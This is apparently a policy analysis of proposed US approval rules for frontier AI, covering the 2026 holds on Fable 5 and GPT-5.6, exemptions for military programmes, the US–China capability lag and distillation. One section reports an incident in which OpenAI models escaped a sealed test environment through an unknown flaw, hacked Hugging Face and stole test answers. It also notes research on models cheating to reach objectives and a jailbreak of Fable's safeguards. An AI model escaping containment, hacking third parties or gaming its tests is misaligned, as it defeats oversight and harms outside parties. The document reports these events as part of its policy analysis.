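Congress has dealt with military AI mostly in separate legislation. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which lawmakers passed in December 2025, has provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A House intelligence bill, H.R. 5167, has a section called "Accelerating review of artificial intelligence capabilities for deployment", according to the legislation site Bill Sponsor. The title gives few details, but it suggests the drafters wanted agencies to get new AI faster, whereas an approval rule would make companies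 wait longer.

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had not published the framework for its approval process and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a model built for the Pentagon needed the same approval as a public chatbot.

### How a state programme differs from a rival company

A company that waits for approval mainly risks losing customers. A military programme doesn't seek customers, so exempting its models takes no sales from a waiting developer. The programme can still compete for chips and researchers, and some researchers might prefer to work where they don't have to wait for approval.

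A state programme may also be secret. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are being careful, which would be hard to get if one of them might be a classified programme.

Most importantly, a government with its own AI programme may also decide whether its rivals' models are approved. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the voluntary preview in the June 2026 executive order lets the US government see certain models before any other partner, and that a classified threshold determines which ones. An agency that reviews a model learns what it can do, and the same government may want to use that model or may have a competing project.

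RUSI describes how these roles already overlap. After Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over using the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A company with that label has little leverage to refuse the government early access. RUSI also reports that President Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies, after the government's deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel. If the government owned a tenth of one developer, it would profit from holding back that developer's competitors.

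A law could reduce these conflicts by keeping the reviewers separate from agencies that buy or build AI. That may be difficult in the United States, where CAISI's mandate now centres on national security.

### What is known about American and Chinese programmes

Publicly known American military programmes rely heavily on commercial models. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. RUSI mentions reports that AI models supported the operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a civilian programme, aims to train scientific models on federal data using the national laboratories' supercomputers.

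Defence contractors can also build their own models. RUSI reports that a group in Britain that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

Less is known about China. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some from the military's Academy of Military Science, described adapting one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military intelligence work. The model was fairly small, so the paper is evidence of interest rather than of a frontier programme. China's approval process wouldn't delay such work, since it covers only services offered to the public.

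A state can also benefit from a frontier model without having its own. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of a hacking operation against about 30 targets.

There is no good public evidence that either government has a secret model more capable than the best commercial ones. This is only weakly reassuring, because a government would try to hide such a model. But training one takes huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and specialists who mostly work for companies, so a wholly separate programme would be hard to staff and conceal.

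It would be much easier for an agency to take a company's model and train it further on classified data. H.R. 5167 has a section on harmonising policies for that kind of training. The most likely exempt competitor in the United States may therefore be a military version of a model whose developer is bound by the rules.

### Models used only inside a company

A rule that requires approval only before release still lets a developer use an unapproved model to build its next one, and companies already use AI this way. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), OpenAI revealed in April that GPT-5.5 had helped optimise the computers it ran on. One of the model's changes made it produce text more than 20% faster. Anthropic had built an agent from Claude to research ways of supervising future models.

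All bound developers have this freedom, so it doesn't put one behind another. It does favour a company with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it might not face a release gate for years. A release gate also gives ordinary developers a reason to keep their best models in-house for longer, where outsiders know least about them.

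Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the American and European rules of 2025 treated in-house systems. They found that unclear definitions could let such systems escape the rules altogether. Companies' compliance was also assessed at a single point in time, although in-house systems keep changing. Regulators also know far less than the companies about what is running in-house.

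A development gate would have to solve the same problems. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, and its staff may start using a good one before training ends. Requiring approval for every version could stop work every few days, but requiring it only for the first would let the developer make the model much more capable after the review. A regulator could instead require a new approval whenever a version scored well above the last approved one on a fixed set of tests, but the regulator would have to trust the company to report the scores or have its own staff on site.

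### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models in a sealed environment. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to get out. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and stole the answers to the test they were taking.

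No release review had applied, because the models were still inside the company. Chatham House adds that the test ran on American chips in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese models wouldn't have prevented it.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the incident to advertise the power of its technology, and the two companies had published few details when Chatham House wrote about it. But the behaviour doesn't seem to have been a complete fluke. That same week, Britain's AI Security Institute published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective.

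The incident changed what people asked Congress to do. A House bill announced on July 23 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others asked Senate leaders in a letter for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the SAFE AI Act.

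### Proposals that reach in-house use

Few of the proposals would make a developer wait before using a model in-house:

| Proposal | What it requires for in-house use | Does the developer have to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No approval until release | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large developers publish how they make decisions about internal use | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's October framework | Developers disclose how they use AI to build new models | No |
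| FRONTIER Act, July text | Nothing in advance, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend internal use | Only after an order |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators test models before internal use | Yes |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the published frameworks in the Great American AI Act draft. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the disclosure proposal in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Publishing a plan takes a developer little time, but it doesn't stop the company from following a bad one. A July proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also wouldn't cover in-house use. SiliconANGLE reports that he wanted a new standards body to evaluate models before their broad release.

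The SAFE AI Act draft goes beyond testing in two ways. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a law, Hugging Face could probably have sought damages from OpenAI. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without delaying their work.

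Even the SAFE AI Act might not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, and a rule that requires more testing before internal use also gives models more chances to escape. The government's evaluators might have insisted on a better-sealed environment, or they might have missed the same unknown flaw. A rule that addressed this risk directly would have to require approval of the test environment before the first test.

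### Do the exemptions defeat the argument?

Between companies, a narrow defence exemption only slightly weakens the claim that everyone waits. A military programme doesn't take companies' customers, and X's advantage over Y in the earlier example is modest. A broad exemption would weaken the claim more, because developers would seek defence contracts partly to avoid the wait. The legislature could limit this by exempting only a model's military use and requiring approval for any commercial product based on it.

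Exempting government programmes does much more damage between countries than within one. Suppose the United States and China agreed to make all their developers wait 60 days before using a new model, but exempted defence. Each government could move its best researchers into the exempt programme, and each would suspect the other of doing so. Equal waits for companies wouldn't reassure a defence ministry worried about the other side's military.

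The usual reply is that no state will let outsiders approve its defence systems. This seems right, because a foreign reviewer would learn what a system can do and could delay it during a war. A legislature that refused any exemption would probably end up with no rule.

A military that is exempt from outside approval can still require its own officials to approve its systems. A 2023 Defense Department directive required senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. This was weaker than outside review because the reviewers belonged to the department, and it could waive the reviews in urgent cases. But it showed that a military can make its own projects wait. A similar internal review could cover the environments in which the military tests its AI models, since the models could escape from a badly sealed environment, as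 OpenAI's did.

Companies can't use the same excuse for their commercial models. They have legitimate secrets to protect, but a government can bind its evaluators to confidentiality. Their stronger objection is that a foreign rival could keep using its own new models while they waited for approval.

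## What happened when the United States held back its leading models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for a few weeks, while their Chinese rivals could release theirs. No statute required the two companies to get approval, and the government had published no standard for them to meet. The episode is still the closest thing to a real test of whether developers lose customers when they wait and their rivals don't.

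### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use for defending computer systems.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use as well as sales. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8,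 remained available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the order removed little danger, because an attacker could get the same help from a Chinese model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

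While the government's controls kept Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

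### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

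OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was acting at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It also said this process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer networks. Delay would harm these users whether or not competitors were also held back, so the objection would apply just as much to a rule that bound every developer.

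Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would open GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began.

### Who had to wait

The two companies were mostly waiting at different times:

| Dates in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
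| June 9 to 12 | On sale | Not yet released |
| June 12 to 25 | Switched off | Not yet released |
| June 26 to 30 | Switched off | Limited preview |
| July 1 to 8 | On sale | Limited preview |
| From July 9 | On sale | On sale |

The restrictions overlapped for only five days. For the first two weeks, a customer who had lost Fable could move to GPT-5.5, which was still on sale. In early July, Anthropic had its best model back while most of OpenAI's customers were still waiting for GPT-5.6.

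Axios named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having had to limit new models. Another American company, Thinking Machines, released its first open-weight model on July 15. The other companies may have avoided limits because their models were weaker. The source who spoke of "Mythos-like" capability also said that "models of that caliber" faced such limits, which suggests a threshold that any American developer could eventually cross. But the government hadn't published a threshold, so a company couldn't tell in advance whether its next model would exceed it.

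Chinese developers faced no such restriction. Within days of the order against Fable, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. In its publicity, Zhipu pointed out that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable".

### Was this licensing?

The executive order of June 2 ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department took Fable off the market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the Commerce directive was a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what the government could do to a company. The think tank also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor his family had invested in.

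The White House rejected the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Later in July, CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the lists of organisations that get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that an official again replied that participation was voluntary.

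That answer doesn't fit the Fable case, because Anthropic was under a binding directive and needed the government to lift it. It fits OpenAI's case better, since OpenAI received a request and, according to Axios' source, had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Fable. But Axios also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. A company that expects an export order if it refuses has to treat such a request as a requirement to get approval before release, and the request to OpenAI had no deadline.

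Anthropic responded by repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It also asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", which it had good reason to want after having to wait alone.

### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. On Arena, a website where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, users preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's broader ranking for text, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The Nasdaq share index fell 1.4% the day after the launch, although MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest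 Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that technology shares were already falling.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was gone, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) conceded that the model performed worse overall than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference.

The restrictions can't have had much to do with how good Kimi K3 was, though some of their critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, took its launch as a warning about what happens when America restrains itself. Moonshot launched K3 only 34 days after the order against Fable, which is very little time to design, train and test a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company had been releasing models regularly, with K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model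 Kimi K2.6* (2026). Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up low-level chip code late in the project, so a working version existed well before the launch.

Kimi K3 also had competition from the start. By July 16, Fable had been available again for 15 days and GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for a week.

Moonshot also lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model, and it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Such a shortage limits how many customers a competitor not bound by the rules can take from a developer that is waiting to release its model. Moonshot got around part of the problem by publishing the weights on July 27, which let other companies run the model on their own computers.

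### Predictions that customers would leave

Much of the June coverage was about what customers might do next. Four days after the order, Gordon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order might give open models a big boost, and quoted an analyst who expected it to increase the use of Chinese ones. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's involvement "hugely bearish" for investors. Zhipu's shares rose more than 30% in a day, which reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior.

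After the order, FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before May 21, 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic's shares were trading by November 2026.

### Usage on OpenRouter

The only week-by-week figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send work to hundreds of competing models. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), calculated each company's share of the text that users sent to models in June:

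| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

Anthropic's traffic rose by more than 20% over the month, from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, although the post concludes that Zhipu took Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's share fell because total traffic grew faster, from about 24 trillion tokens to 32 trillion. The share was down 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but the peak was the week Anthropic launched Fable. Compared with the week before the launch, it was down 1.5 points.

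Zhipu's growth may have come mostly from other Chinese companies. The four in the table's last row lost 8.5 points after the order while Zhipu gained 6.7, so the combined Chinese share fell slightly. The zeros listed for Zhipu can't be right, because the post's daily figures for its previous model imply a share of nearly 2% in early June. Correcting them would make Zhipu's gain smaller. GLM-5.2 would also have attracted users without the order against Fable, since it was new and cost a tenth as much.

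Developers had been moving to Chinese models for months before the restrictions. In February, Gülen (2026) reported that Chinese models had a 61% market share on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Among American companies using OpenRouter, the Chinese share had been above 30% every week since early February and had reached as much as 46%, according to CNBC figures in Quartz (2026). By late July, Chinese models accounted for about 60% of American companies' token usage there, according to eWeek (2026).

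That jump is the best evidence that the restrictions drove customers away, though the two figures may not be measured the same way. Quartz reports that the episode left many businesses looking for alternatives, but both articles give cost as the main reason for choosing Chinese models. Lindy, an American start-up that moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek in June, cut the cost of running its models by 90%. Fable cost $50 per million tokens of output, compared with $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Customers who left over a price difference that large would probably have left without the restrictions.

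### What American businesses paid for

OpenRouter's users are unusually likely to switch, because the marketplace exists to make switching easy. Ramp, which handles business spending, has data on more typical customers, from a sample of 70,000 companies according to Willison (2026).

The share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points to 42.4% in June, the month Fable became unavailable, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). OpenAI's share was flat at 39.5%. Ramp estimated the use of open and Chinese models by counting customers of platforms that offer many models. Only 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such platforms, and 93.2% of those businesses also paid Anthropic.

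Business adoption changed little afterwards. Anthropic reached 43.5% of businesses in July and 43.8% in August, while OpenAI stayed just below 40%. The platforms' share rose slightly to 6.4% by August, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that Chinese models didn't seem to have caused a fall in AI spending that month.

Fable sold poorly after its return. In its first month back, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes this to Fable's price, about twice Sol's. The interruption may also have contributed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining that the returned model refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks, and that they would soon have to pay extra to use it fully.

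Ramp's figures could miss some losses. Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays anything, so a company that moved half its work from Claude to GLM-5.2 would still count as an Anthropic customer. The figures also cover only American businesses, although the order targeted foreigners, who had the most reason to worry about losing access again. The evidence about foreign customers is mainly individual cases, such as Siemens adopting Alibaba's Qwen models.

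Revenue kept growing at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised sales were $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and more than $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Willison quotes a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. Both companies might have grown faster without the restrictions. In October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could cause revenue losses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but that warning was about future losses and doesn't show how much revenue the June restrictions cost the company.

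### How a rule for every developer would differ

The government restrained particular companies, so the episode is mainly evidence about selective restraint, which should hurt a developer more than a common rule with the same wait. Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company. If every American developer had been waiting to release its newest model, customers looking for something newer would have had to go abroad. Anthropic still kept its American business customers, which suggests that American developers would lose few customers at home under a common rule with a wait of two or three weeks.

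The same may not be true of a wait of 60 or 90 days. Most of Anthropic's business didn't depend on Fable. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models, and Fable for 11.4%. A developer can rely on revenue from its older models for a few weeks, but during a three-month review a rival might release something better than all of them.

The order came suddenly, which makes the comparison harder. Customers had used Fable for only three days, so few had built much around it. If the government had withdrawn it after three months, many more would have had to rebuild their software. An ordinary release gate wouldn't cause that problem because customers can't depend on a model they have never had. They would also know roughly when to expect the model. In June they didn't know, and Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, asked CNBC, "Who knows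 what the top model will be in three weeks?" A rule with a fixed deadline would give customers less reason to look for alternatives than the government did in 2026.

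## How much of a lead would approval use up?

The government held back Fable 5 for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for 13. A permanent approval rule could make developers wait longer, and for every new model. Whether rivals not bound by the rule would catch up in that time depends on the developer's lead, which is how many months those rivals take to match its best models.

### How far behind the unbound competitors are

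Most measurements compare America's best closed models with either Chinese or open-weight ones. These are largely the same rivals, because nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured both, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its later findings on particular skills. CAISI tests Chinese models for the US government. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking abilities in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

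| Measured by | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, many subjects | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many subjects | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
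| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. This method is generous to open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it could be as good, given the margin of error. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

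For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the stricter test Kimi was five months behind on its first day. The lag then grew by a day each day until somebody released a better open-weight model, so the average lag is longer than the lag on launch day.

The comparison of Chinese and American models used a different test, which counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The drop from seven months to four in the table doesn't show that China narrowed the gap in 2026, because both the method and the group of models changed. Epoch AI's earlier figure for open-weight models, from January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by that measure the gap had grown slightly.

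CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam. From the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that a model's chance of solving a task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

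### Why private tests show a longer lag

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old at the time. Much of the difference between two months and eight comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included two whose questions are not public:

| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
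| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model was one point behind Opus 4.6 on the public science test, but 16 and 17 points behind on the two private ones. Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on the published questions or similar ones and adjusting it repeatedly, which is harder to do with questions they have never seen. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more of this than closed ones, so its four-month figure may understate the gap.

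Outside testers can also make a model look worse than it is by running it badly. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models. CAISI checked for this by repeating one of DeepSeek's published tests, and got the same result. A business choosing a model for its own work is much like a private tester, since the developer has never seen its tasks either.

DeepSeek has at other times described a wider gap. Its technical paper on V4 put the lag at about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that China's AI industry trailed America's by six to 18 months, mainly for lack of computing power, Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

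### Hacking, and the figures since July

A model's lag can vary by skill. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from only a few simulated networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

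Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models. In a preliminary UK AISI / CAISI assessment, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The institutes also asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

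The institutes didn't convert these scores into months. In an interview with Froman, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations put the lag in hacking at about six months.

On general tests, Kimi K3 was closer. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, lists scores on Epoch AI's index of 158 for Kimi K3 and 163 for Anthropic's Fable 5. GPT-5.5 had scored 158 in April, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about three months behind when it came out. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, which can move a model's score by a point or two.

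The gap may be widening again. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened export controls and cracked down on copying. For the calculations below, seven months is a reasonable middle estimate of the lead, and four months is a cautious one.

### Unreleased models and slower American developers

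All these tests compare models that outsiders can use. American companies keep some of their best models in-house, for safety or commercial reasons, so their real lead may be longer than the public one. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in November. The public lead is seven months, but the real lead is ten. If the Chinese company had instead finished its model in August and held it until November, the real lead would also be seven months.

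The published figures also cover only the best American models. In April, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, behind GPT-5.5 at 158. If the American leader is seven months ahead of China, an American company three months behind the leader is only four months ahead of China, so the same approval rule would use up a larger share of its lead.

### One delay or many

Let *L* be the lead in months and *d* the time approval takes. Assume for now that rivals don't slow down and that a developer waiting under a development gate makes no progress.

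Under a release gate, every model reaches customers *d* months late, but the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next. The public lead drops to *L* − *d* and stays there.

Under a development gate, each generation adds another *d* months, so after *n* generations the lead is

*L* − *n* × *d*.

With a lead of seven months, this gives:

| Generations approved | Release gate, 1 month | Release gate, 3 months | Development gate, 1 month | Development gate, 3 months |
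|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 4 | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 5 months behind |

With a three-month wait, a development gate ends the lead during the third generation. If each generation takes six months to build, that is a little over two years after the rule starts. With a one-month wait, the lead lasts seven generations, or about four years.

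But a regulator could also require approval for smaller upgrades. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 about ten weeks apart. If a developer had to wait a month for approval after each upgrade of that size before starting work on the next, it would lose its seven-month lead in just under two years. So a development gate should cover only large increases in ability, or the developer will spend much of its time waiting.

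### Testing and research during the wait

The formulas count every day of the review as lost, but some of that time would have gone into testing anyway. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. If a 30-day government review ran at the same time, the rule would add only 16 days. Over four generations, Anthropic would lose 64 days rather than 120. If the regulator refused to start until the company had finished its own tests, the rule would add all 30 days each time.

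Engineers also don't go home during a review. If the rule stops them only from using the new model in-house, they can carry on with the old one. Suppose the new model would make them *v* times as fast. In *d* months with the old model, they do work that would have taken *d*/*v* months with the new one, so the real loss is

*d* × (1 − 1/*v*).

In a 30-day wait, a company loses six days if the new model would make its researchers 25% faster, 15 days if it would double their speed, and 24 days if it would make them five times as fast. The more AI speeds up research, the closer the loss from a development gate comes to the full wait. A rule against training the next model would use up more of the lead, because the chips set aside for that training could sit idle.

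A developer can also rebuild its lead between reviews if it works faster than its rivals. If American developers progressed 20% faster than Chinese ones, six months of work would add 1.2 months to their lead. That would more than make up for a one-month wait but not a three-month one. There is little sign of such a difference so far, since most estimates of the lag have stayed between four and eight months. But if AI begins to do most of the research, the company with the best in-house model could pull ahead quickly, and a development gate would then use up much more of its lead than the formula suggests.

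### Rivals that learn from the leader

The assumption that rivals don't slow down is probably wrong too. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they would have to wait longer for anything an American rule held back.

One way they learn is *distillation*, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. American companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. According to SCSP, Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, in at least 44.8 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million of these to people connected with Alibaba, who it says used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. MiniMax, another of the four, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

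*America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in China, by contrast describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. Whether or not distillation is theft, a company that copies new models within a day of their release has to wait if the release is delayed.

Let *s* be the share of the delay that passes to rivals. If American developers wait two months and Chinese ones fall one month behind schedule as a result, *s* is 50%. After *n* generations under a development gate, the loss is

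*n* × *d* × (1 − *s*).

Four generations would change a seven-month lead as follows:

| Share passed to rivals | Lead left with 1-month waits | Lead left with 3-month waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 months | 5 months behind |
| 25% | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 50% | 5 months | 1 month |
| 75% | 6 months | 4 months |

Nobody has measured *s*. In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide China's AI abilities into those built with its own computing, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. An American slowdown would mostly hold back the second kind, though smuggled chips would keep working.

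Kimi K3's uneven results are some evidence that distillation matters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model did well on general tests and badly at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, leaving few such answers to copy. That would fit the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable. But the best American models had made an unusually large jump in hacking ability that April, so Moonshot might have been behind even without the filters.

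There are also reasons to think *s* is well below 100%. McGuire told Froman that distillation replaces only part of the training process, so a Chinese company still needs a lot of computing power for the rest. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and that test scores can't distinguish these advances from copying.

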